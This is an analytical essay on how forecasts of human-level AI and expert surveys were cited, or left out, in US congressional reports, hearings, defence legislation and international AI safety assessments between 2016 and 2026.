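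It is hard to tell which experts the sentence refers to. Its footnote in the 2020 edition reads only "Ibid., pp. 7-9", which points to the work cited in the previous footnote, an introduction to AI for non-technical managers that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center published in April 2020. But in the 2019 editions, which predate that introduction, the footnote on general AI is numbered one lower. Someone seems to have inserted the footnote citing the introduction in 2020 without changing the "Ibid." after it. The footnote before the inserted one cites the 2016 White House report, which has its paragraph on general AI on page 7. The introduction might contain a similar remark, but the White House report is the more likely source.

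If so, Congress was reading a summary of a summary. The White House's "at least decades" had become "many decades", and the private-sector experts had become experts in general. The range starting in 2030 and the survey giving a 50% chance by 2040 were missing. By November 2020 the service could have cited a proper survey, because the 2016 wave had been public for three years. Its median of 2061, then 41 years away, would have supported "many decades" as a description of the median forecast, but the respondents differed too widely to support a claim of general agreement.

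The forecast affected which questions reached Congress, although the service did not recommend waiting and does not make recommendations as a rule. The list of issues at the front of the 2020 edition covers the balance of commercial and government funding, defence procurement, oversight, ethics, legislation and competition with other countries. All of these issues concern the narrow AI of the time. The sentence after the one on general AI begins with "Nevertheless" and turns to investment in narrow AI. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that general AI was a matter for a later Congress.

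### A race without an agreed date

Four years later, another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, treated AGI as urgent. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported in November 2024 that the first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission used a demanding definition of AGI, under which systems must be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

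A race implies a view about timing even when nobody states one. The original Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, and a government would hardly organise a crash programme for something it expected in 2060. The White House's 2016 argument left out policies like the commission's proposal, which makes sense if human-level AI is near but wastes a great deal of money if it is decades away. A supporter of the race could have cited the 2023 survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and the danger of a rival getting there first. An opponent could have cited the same survey's median of 2047 and asked what the programme would do for two decades. An explicit estimate of the odds would at least have let Congress see which of these arguments it was accepting.

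### A legal duty to look ahead

In 2025 Congress chose a much cheaper measure, a steering committee. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in July to require the secretary of defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. The idea then went into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the version that negotiators from both chambers unveiled in December. That version renamed the panel the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but kept its focus on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

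The bill became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the deadline for setting up the committee remained 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

Whether Congress has asked for a forecast is less clear, because commentators describe the duty differently:

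- AGORA lists assessing AI "trajectories", along with risks and the progress of adversaries.
- The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs that database, also writes of analysing the trajectory of emerging technologies, and adds that the committee must form policies for systems "approaching artificial general intelligence".
- Lawfare, a publication on national security law, writes that the committee is to "forecast AI development".
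- ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned over the bill's AI provisions, has the committee analysing AGI "trajectories and timelines".
- Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, emphasise policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, as does the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, which mentions shaping the Pentagon's advanced AI strategy.

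The committee could satisfy a duty to analyse trajectories by giving a probability for each year, or by describing which technologies are improving and which are not, as GO-Science did in its 2026 scenarios. ARI's word "timelines" suggests the first, but ARI had an interest in presenting the provision as ambitious. The safest reading is that Congress has required officials to consider where AI is heading and left them to decide whether to estimate dates.

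Any date the committee gave would also depend largely on how it defined AGI, and Lawfare points out that the statute has no definition. The committee could report that AGI had arrived, citing some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll, or that it was 15 years away, citing the median of the December 2024 survey wave. That wave came out four months before the committee's deadline, so the committee will have more recent survey evidence than any of the earlier American documents had.

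An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June 2026 would have the Pentagon's digital and AI office create a dedicated cell to "continuously monitor, assess, and report on" progress towards AGI in China and other adversaries. This resembles the council's 2016 recommendation that the government monitor milestones in other countries, but adds a full-time staff. The office would also prepare strategies to prevent other states from stealing the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

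### Reading a missing survey

The White House research plan cites no survey on general AI, but the companion report released with it cites one. The plan's omission therefore does not show that the White House was unaware of such surveys. Officials can know about a survey and still leave it out because the claim it would support seems uncontroversial, or because the document is about something else.

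A document that leaves out the surveys may still reflect officials' views on timing. The proposal for a race to AGI implies a fairly early date, and the research plan's emphasis on work that industry will not fund implies a late one. Readers can often infer the assumed date by asking which recommendations would be a mistake if AGI came in five years, and which would be a mistake if it came in 40. Many make sense in either case. The defence committee, for example, takes a few officials' time and is worth having whether the median is 2042 or 2061, so omitting the survey from the case for such a measure does little harm.

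The omission matters more where a writer relies on expert opinion without identifying the experts. The phrase "Experts generally agree" in the Congressional Research Service's paper implies the authority of a survey but gives the reader no sample, question or date to check. Readers also can't see when the claim has gone out of date. If the 2019 edition had cited a median of 2061, later survey waves would have made the figure look old and given someone a reason to replace it.

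## Testimony and legislative hearings

Unlike readers of a briefing that says "experts generally agree", lawmakers at a hearing can ask an expert where a date for human-level AI comes from. Witnesses gave such dates at several hearings in the US Congress between July 2023 and September 2025. In those passages, they relied on colleagues who had changed their minds, people inside AI companies, measured trends or their own judgement, and not on a survey median.

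### Colleagues who had changed their minds

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. They were Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people can keep control of AI; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

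In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told senators that he and other leading scientists thought human-level AI could come "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years". He meant systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, an easier milestone than the surveys' high-level machine intelligence. As evidence, he said that systems such as ChatGPT had changed his own estimate, which had been between a few decades and a century. He added that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, now also expected a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought machines still lacked parts of reasoning.

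Bengio was most worried by the early end of the range. He wrote that if human-level AI came within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably not have time to prepare. Focusing on the early case is a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast, but how much weight that case deserves depends on its probability, which he did not give.

Russell reported something like an informal poll in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, writing that "every single AI researcher I have spoken to in the last year" had told him that AGI felt much closer than before. His definition of AGI was demanding, requiring machines to match or exceed people in every relevant dimension. He didn't say how many researchers he had spoken to, and those who discuss AGI with a prominent expert on AI control are probably not typical of the field. He also quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind,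 who would not be surprised by something like AGI in the next decade, and Hinton, whose estimate had fallen from 30 to 50 years or more to between 5 and 20. Both professors' testimony included Hinton's change of mind, so a senator who treated the two statements as independent evidence would have counted his view twice.

Forecasts in the next survey of researchers, three months after the hearing, also shifted to much earlier dates, but the median was still later than Bengio's estimate of two decades.

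Russell's own view was more cautious than those he quoted. He thought more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves. Researchers still had to build systems that could keep a consistent internal model of the world, accumulate discoveries as science does, and manage their own activity over long periods. He said it was very difficult to predict when they would succeed.

Russell then told a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. In 2016 the White House had used Herbert Simon's premature prediction about chess to make the opposite point. Neither story shows whether experts are more likely to expect AI too early or too late. Russell's stronger argument was that it is better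 to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. That holds for almost any date as long as preparing takes little money or effort, and most of his proposals met that condition or were useful anyway. For example, he wanted regulators to remove from the market any system that defames real people or helps someone make a biological weapon.

### "Not decades away"

Amodei gave no date for AGI at the hearing. He said that in two to three years AI might be able to supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). He was extrapolating from six months of work with biosecurity specialists, who had found that the models of the time could already supply some of the steps, though unreliably.

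The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, conflated this forecast with the others. He told the witnesses that on superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree, we're not decades away", and suggested it was perhaps a couple of years off. None of them had said that. Amodei answered that the risks from truly autonomous models were further off than the biological ones, though perhaps not by much. Bengio first said he completely agreed about the timeline, then said it could be a few years or "a couple of decades", because research is impossible to predict. Russell's reply didn't mention dates. Amodei and Bengio corrected the chairman so politely that a hurried reader of the record would come away with his version.

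No senator asked where any of the dates came from. No one questioned Bengio's statement in the same answer that, by his calculations, good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Russell. When Russell described spending three years negotiating with a social media platform for data, Amy Klobuchar accepted the short timeline without asking for evidence, remarking that with AI there didn't seem to be three years to spare.

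The most useful exchange about timing came when Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about the supply of chips from Taiwan. Amodei replied that some very dangerous uses of AI were two to three years away, while moving chip production to the United States would take more like five to seven. Comparing a forecast with the time a policy needs shows how accurate the forecast has to be. Even if those uses took twice as long to arrive as Amodei predicted, the factories would barely be ready in time.

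### Two conclusions from the same uncertainty

In late 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues invited experts to a series of AI Insight Forums. The forum on 6 December covered "doomsday scenarios", and two participants gave the senators very different advice.

In *Written statement* (2023), Bourgon, chief executive of the non-profit MIRI, wrote in a heading that developers are likely to build systems "soon" that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. He was more hesitant in the text below it, where he called forecasting notoriously difficult and wrote that "a growing number of AI researchers", none of whom he named, thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, and possibly within a few years. That phrase could describe growth from 5% of the field to 10%, or from 40% to 60%. The newest survey then public had a median forecast of 2060, which is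 compatible with a growing minority holding this view but doesn't support the heading's "likely" and "soon".

His proposals were the most demanding any of these witnesses made to Congress. He wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Governments would keep a registry of advanced chips and confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored computer clusters. A senator weighing these restrictions would want to know whether such AI was ten years away or forty.

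But Bourgon's case depends less on an early date than his heading implies. He argued that nobody knows how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend, and that solving this problem could take more than one generation of research. If he is right, even AI that arrives in 2060 could come too soon. A senator who doubted him would need to dispute how hard the problem is, and surveys about arrival dates can't settle that.

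Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had coined in a *Financial Times* essay that Russell also cites. She compared it with "the God particle", the nickname for the Higgs boson. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, people feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had published papers on the possibility, and the laboratory still answers questions about it on its website. This has not happened, and Omaar thought halting the research would have been misguided.

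The comparison is a fair warning about how alarm spreads, but one false alarm about a different machine is weak evidence that the alarm about AI is false. Many of the people raising the alarm about AI also build it, unlike most people who feared the collider. Omaar still wrote that policymakers have to deal with the possible risk, because some experts warn about AGI, others dismiss the warnings, and policymakers are "unable to know which group is right about the future".

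She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Its staff would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, and decide in advance whom to notify and how to respond if a system passed them. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. She thought this more promising than a scientific panel like the one on climate change, which might reach only a brittle consensus because research on AI safety is so new. The only expert survey she cited was about which catastrophic scenarios researchers find most plausible. She gave no date for AGI, and her institute would be useful whether or not AGI is near.

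Bourgon and Omaar agreed that nobody can say when AGI will arrive, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Bourgon would stop developers until scientists were convinced it was safe to continue, while Omaar would let them continue and have someone monitor for AGI. Monitoring works only if people can recognise AGI when it arrives and still have time to carry out the response plan. Bourgon doubted they would have time, because he expected people to lose control soon after developers became able to build smarter-than-human systems. Agreeing on an arrival date would therefore have done little to resolve the dispute.

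Senator Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who received both statements, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The committee is closer to Omaar's idea of monitoring than to Bourgon's idea of a coalition, though there is no evidence that either statement influenced him.

### What people inside the companies expect

The same Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September 2024. The witnesses included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years; and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*).

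In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner said the gap between public debate and the AI companies was widest on AGI, which she defined as AI "roughly as smart as a human". She said outsiders often treated it as science fiction or marketing, but inside the companies it was an "entirely serious goal", which many people thought achievable within 10 or 20 years and some in as little as one to three. She based this on her time on OpenAI's board, her research at Georgetown University and her contacts in the industry.

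Toner's account is good evidence that the companies' staff mean what they say about AGI, rather than just making a sales pitch. It is weaker evidence that they are right. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to take a job building it, so the companies would employ many of them even if the belief were mistaken. Toner gave no figures for "many" and "some", so senators could not tell whether a fringe or a third of the staff held the one-to-three-year view.

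She didn't cite the researcher survey published that January, which would have supported her testimony. Its respondents, who mostly worked at universities, gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, the end of her shortest range.

Toner also told the subcommittee that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there is no good neutral method for deciding between them. A survey can show how common each opinion is in a defined group, which senators did not know, but it can't show which opinion is correct. Toner didn't claim to know how long there was to prepare, but thought a real possibility of human-level AI within a decade or two required significant preparation now.

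She recommended that developers of high-stakes systems disclose their capability tests, safety tests, internal deployments and serious incidents, so that officials could see progress as it happened. Independent auditors would check the companies' reports. With this information, officials would have less need for a median forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Congress would prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly or slowly, depending on the disclosures. The measures would also help with present-day AI.

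At the same hearing, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, gave his own estimate that AGI could plausibly be built "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He told senators that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, a better result than he had achieved after years of training as a teenager.

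This is a vivid example of rapid progress, but programming contests set short, precisely defined problems, unlike most paid work. Saunders acknowledged that there were "significant gaps to close". He had less reason to exaggerate than a company executive would, because he had resigned and was criticising his former employer. But his argument for new rules also depended on a short timeline, since he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. The three years end in September 2027.

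### One company date at two hearings

A forecast by Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, dominated the House Select Committee hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" in June 2025. Clark told the committee that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Later in the hearing he spoke without hedging of powerful AI arriving on those dates. The quotations come from *Congress Asks Better Questions* by the blogger thezvi, who worked from the video rather than a transcript, so the wording may not be exact.

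Several members took the subject seriously. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. The requirement would bind developers whenever AGI arrived, so members could support it without agreeing on a date. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that will soon do their own research and development. Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence, but her time ran out before anyone could reply. In thezvi's member-by-member account, nobody asks Clark how he arrived at his date.

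A member of Congress asked Clark whether the law should require outside experts to check the companies' safety testing. Clark replied that it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year and before powerful AI arrived. On his timetable, agreed tests would be ready around June 2026 and powerful AI could follow about six months later. That would leave Congress very little time to pass a law requiring the tests. Either Clark did not think his date was firm enough to legislate on, or he was content for testing to remain voluntary when powerful AI arrived. Thezvi thought he should have said yes.

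Three months later, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited Clark's forecast to a House Oversight subcommittee. According to the official record, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he said Clark expected "transformative AI" as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Hammond was using as supporting evidence a forecast that another committee had not questioned, much as papers for Congress had repeated the White House's "decades" a few years earlier.

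Hammond's other evidence, METR's time horizons, was easier to check. These had doubled every four to seven months for six years. He said GPT-5 could handle software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, so AI was two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, away from doing a full day's work by itself. His arithmetic is right, since two doublings give about nine hours. But he left out the success rate, which is only 50% for METR's headline figure, so a full-day horizon would not mean that AI could reliably do a day's work unaided. With that caveat, his forecast proved too cautious, as GO-Science reported a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, five months after he spoke.

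The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, had opened by saying that some experts warned that AGI "or the singularity" was "just a few years away", while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. She named no experts on either side and treated the two terms as synonyms. Later, she told Hammond that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had said the singularity could come as early as 2026, and asked him to define the word and give his own estimate. Hammond described it as the point at which AI can build its own successors. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like it this decade. Mace said that people in the technology industry had told her it would take 1,000 or 2,000 days, meaning by mid-2028 or early 2031.

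This exchange came close to testing one forecast against another, but Mace didn't ask what Musk's date was based on, and all the dates she put to Hammond came from the technology industry. When she asked what it would take for AI to build its own successors, Hammond said he leaned towards 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by that year in a 1999 book, and Hammond thought current trends suggested he was right. Kurzweil's prediction deserves some credit for having looked good for 26 years, but it was about human-level AI, and nobody pointed out that this might arrive years apart from AI that can build its own successors.

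John McGuire, the next member to raise the subject, told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026", although Hammond had just called that date aggressive. McGuire then asked the other witnesses for their dates. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, had already told the subcommittee that she was far more sceptical about AGI because too little was known. She now said it would take longer because the idea was still "a little bit more hypothetical". Kinsey Fabrizio, head of the Consumer Technology Association, agreed with her. Neither gave a year, and no one corrected the date McGuire had attributed to Hammond.

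### What a hearing can test

The table converts the witnesses' estimates into calendar years. It leaves out Amodei, Omaar, Turner Lee and Fabrizio, who gave no date for human-level AI.

| Witness | Hearing or forum | Date | What would arrive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | July 2023 | By 2043, possibly within a few years | AI at least equal to people at most cognitive tasks | His own revised estimate, and those of Hinton and LeCun |
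| Russell | July 2023 | None of his own; quotes Hinton's 2028–2043 | AI equal to people in every relevant dimension | Researchers he had spoken to, Hassabis and Hinton |
| Bourgon | December 2023 | By 2033, as others' view | General human-level AI | Unnamed researchers |
| Toner | September 2024 | By 2034 or 2044 for many, 2025–2027 for some | AI roughly as smart as a human | Staff of AI companies |
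| Saunders | September 2024 | As early as 2027 | AI better than people at most economically valuable work | One model's contest result, and his time at OpenAI |
| Clark | June 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | His own judgement as an Anthropic executive |
| Hammond | September 2025 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Kurzweil's prediction and current trends |

Company insiders became a more important source of dates over these two years. In July 2023 the two professors discussed when human-level AI would come, while Anthropic's chief executive gave a date only for biological risk. In 2025 an Anthropic executive supplied the date, a think-tank economist repeated it, and a subcommittee chair quoted Musk. But the evidence for a trend is thin. Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee before Bengio did, and the 2024 hearing was designed to focus on insiders. These are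 also only a few American hearings. A survey median may have entered the record at others, in Washington or in the British, Canadian or Australian parliaments.

Committees choose witnesses who will argue for something, so a panel is not a reliable sample of expert opinion. Each of these witnesses wanted Congress to act, and those who gave an early date mostly used it to support their proposals. They may still be right. Bengio's view of AI's dangers came with his revised estimate, and anyone who expected AGI in three years would probably ask for something. But a researcher who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to testify about it, so panels on AGI probably lean towards early dates. Surveys have a similar problem with people who don't reply, but their organisers can report the response rate.

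Hearings also leave little time to examine a forecast. At the 2025 House Oversight Committee hearing, members had five minutes each, and McGuire asked witnesses to answer as quickly as possible. A member who spent one minute on how someone arrived at a forecast of 2029 would have four minutes left for jobs, China or energy.

Written questions sent after a hearing don't have that limit. Blumenthal kept the record of the July 2023 hearing open for two weeks so that senators could submit them. The House hearing's record lists one set of written questions, from the senior Democrat, Shontel Brown, to Turner Lee, one of the two witnesses who had given no year.

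## International scientific assessments

Scientists who write international assessments of AI have weeks or months to question a forecast and dozens of colleagues to check their work, while members of Congress have a few minutes. Yoshua Bengio, who testified to the Senate in July 2023, has since chaired three such assessments, and he co-chairs a United Nations (UN) panel that published a fourth in July 2026. All four describe experts' disagreement about AI's progress or its risks, but they seldom report how many experts hold each view, which a survey of researchers can measure.

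### Who writes them

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support an international report on the science of AI safety. Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) came first and took six months. A full report followed in January 2025. Shorter updates began in October 2025, and a second full report came out in February 2026.

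The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, with help from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Independent scientists write the text, decide what goes in and make no policy recommendations. Britain's nominee in 2024 was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. Her office had quoted survey forecasts of 2040 to 2068 six months earlier, so she was probably familiar with the surveys.

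An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two International AI Safety Reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, but none from the United States. The US government, which has the most influence over the American companies that build many of the leading models, therefore had no nominee commenting on the latest report.

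Bengio and the secretariat seek the panel's agreement on the text. In 2024, any member who still disagreed could record an objection, and only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. He thought the tone excessively negative, worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and asked for more on human rights. Nobody recorded an objection about the pace of progress, perhaps because the wording on pace was too broad to contradict anyone's view.

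Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but let them review later drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers in 2025, and OpenAI joined in 2026.

The interim report's team did not require its sources to be peer reviewed, but it set other standards, such as explaining their methods, admitting their limitations and having influenced the field. The 2023 researcher survey seems to meet these standards. But the report was about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The team distinguished this from AGI, which it defined as a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Because general-purpose AI already exists, the team could describe its progress without giving a date for AGI.

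| Assessment | Contributors | How fast AI will advance | What follows for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 experts | Slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly | Seek consensus, and put resources into understanding and reducing the risks |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 experts | Anything from slow to extremely rapid | Expect to make decisions without much evidence; early warning systems may help |
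| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | From a plateau to rapid acceleration by 2030 | Plan for several scenarios and monitor indicators |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 panel members | Rapid progress so far, and accelerating in some areas | Invest in measurement and in countries' ability to assess AI |

### "Some experts" and "other experts"

The interim report came out four months after AI Impacts and its collaborators published their 2023 survey, in which the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047. Bengio names no researcher survey when he discusses future capabilities or losing control of AI, and he gives no date for human-level AI. He reports that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was "possible or likely".

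Part of that disagreement may come from the wording. Someone who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 10% chance could belong to either group, because a 10% chance is enough to call something possible. Asking survey respondents for probabilities avoids this problem.

Bengio's account of why experts disagree is much better. Some researchers thought that recent gains reflected real improvements in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, perhaps with some moderately new ideas, could produce AI that broadly matches or exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks. Others argued that today's systems lack basic parts of intelligence, including causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to form abstractions from limited data, and that more computing power will not provide them. If so, progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and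 could take many years. Officials can watch for evidence on these points, as they can for the conditions GO-Science lists under which the current approach could falter.

In discussing loss of control of AI, Bengio explained why he did not rely on opinion. He wrote that expert opinion can provide guidance where research is scarce, but it "cannot replace research". That is a fair reason to give a survey median little weight, but it applies equally to phrases such as "some experts", which also convey opinion without indicating how common it is. Bengio wrote that "a subset of researchers" now believed that highly capable AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight, could come sooner than previously thought. He cited three works but did not say how large the subset was. He also mentioned that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI,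 but a petition, unlike a survey, does not count the people who disagree.

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same wide range for the pace of progress. It reports that some experts thought the larger dangers, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI, were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within the next few years. The newest survey median then available, which put HLMI 22 years away, was 15 months old. It would have shown where the middle of the field stood on a related question, but it would not have settled the dispute, since AI could do great harm long before it outperforms people at everything.

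The text was out of date before publication because OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, after the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. AI Impacts was collecting answers for its next survey that month, and respondents put HLMI five years earlier than the 2023 respondents had.

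### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

Bengio wrote in the foreword to the 2026 edition that his team had added forecasts and scenarios to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP expert panel, and the scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was "little expert consensus" on how AI would develop by 2030.

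In the chapter on AI's capabilities by 2030, the team used forecasts of narrow, measurable results:

- Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of a set of undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030.
- Their median forecast for AI's share of US electricity consumption was 7.4% by the end of 2030.
- In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI does month-long research projects better than human researchers.

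Forecasts like these are easier to check than a date for HLMI, and the first of them already looks wrong. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the best FrontierMath score as 88% in 2026, up from 19% in January 2025. The two reports may not refer to exactly the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the level experts expected by 2030 about four years early.

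Subtracting four years from every expert forecast would be a mistake. Mathematics has clear right answers, which makes it easier to train AI on, and Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how far such gains will carry over to other fields. There is also a selection effect. Scientists writing about AI progress mention o3, or the gold medals that AI systems won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, because those results surprised people, while expected achievements that failed to arrive get less attention. Even so, if researchers underestimate progress on a test only a few years ahead, they could be doing the same with HLMI.

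The OECD described four ways that AI could develop by 2030 and considered all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
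| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own errors on longer tasks | Companies keep scaling up, but returns shrink and reasoning skills generalise less than they hoped | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many digital tasks that would take a person a month | Larger training runs and new methods overcome current limits | Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years |
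| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though it still largely lags in physical ones | Rapid gains continue, and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The fourth scenario meets most definitions of AGI by 2030 but falls short of HLMI, which also includes physical tasks. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for any of the four scenarios, and GO-Science also declined to give probabilities for its own scenarios four months later. Here too, citing the 2023 survey's probabilities for early dates would have given officials a reason to plan for the scenario, which calling it "plausible" does not.

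The scenario in which progress stalls describes capabilities close to those AI already had when the report came out, judging by the time horizon GO-Science gave for that month. The team used only evidence published before December 2025.

The team's projection of computing power for training is also confusing. The chapter on progress to 2030 says that training runs could use about 3,000 times more computing power by 2030 if the current fivefold annual growth continues, but the key points at the start of the chapter give a 125-fold increase. Fivefold annual growth multiplies computing power by 125 in three years and by about 3,000 in five, so the two figures probably start from different years. An official who read only the key points would expect far less growth.

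The team also discussed how long people take to adopt AI, which survey respondents are asked to ignore when they answer the HLMI question. Software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. AI that matches doctors at diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. Some researchers expect these delays to shrink quickly once organisations see gains in productivity, while others think organisations and regulators always take years to adapt. A government planning for job losses needs to estimate when AI will be adopted as well as when the technology will arrive. For cyberattacks, the arrival date matters more, because attackers don't need regulatory approval.

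The team concluded that policymakers could underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances that prove to have little practical use, so planning for several scenarios was "essential". They advised monitoring AI's performance on realistic tasks, how quickly training methods improve, and whether new kinds of ability appear. The team does not make policy recommendations, but this comes close to recommending that policymakers prepare now, and only in ways that would make sense in any of the four scenarios.

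### What forty people could agree on

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members, two of them from the United States, come from 37 countries and serve as individuals rather than government representatives. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, the members joined in February 2026 and wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

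Members had to agree broadly with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. Bengio's co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the report is the minimum they all accept. She meant this as a reason to take the warnings seriously, since the most contested claims had needed the most evidence. The need for agreement also makes a date for AGI unlikely to appear in the final text, because few subjects divide experts more. A survey result would be easier to agree on, as members could all accept that researchers gave a median of 2047 without sharing that view.

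The panel's agreement with Bengio's earlier reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. Bengio sits on the panel, and at least four other members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) had helped write one of those reports or advised on it. Treating the two series as independent assessments would therefore count some people's views twice.

The panel's summary gives no date for human-level AI. It describes the pace of progress using measured trends, chiefly that the length of some software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Task length would grow eightfold in a year if it doubled every four months, and a little over threefold if it doubled every seven, so "soon" could mean quite different dates.

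At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and undermine its ability to provide evidence. The panel leaves decisions to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of member states. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first session for that July in Geneva.

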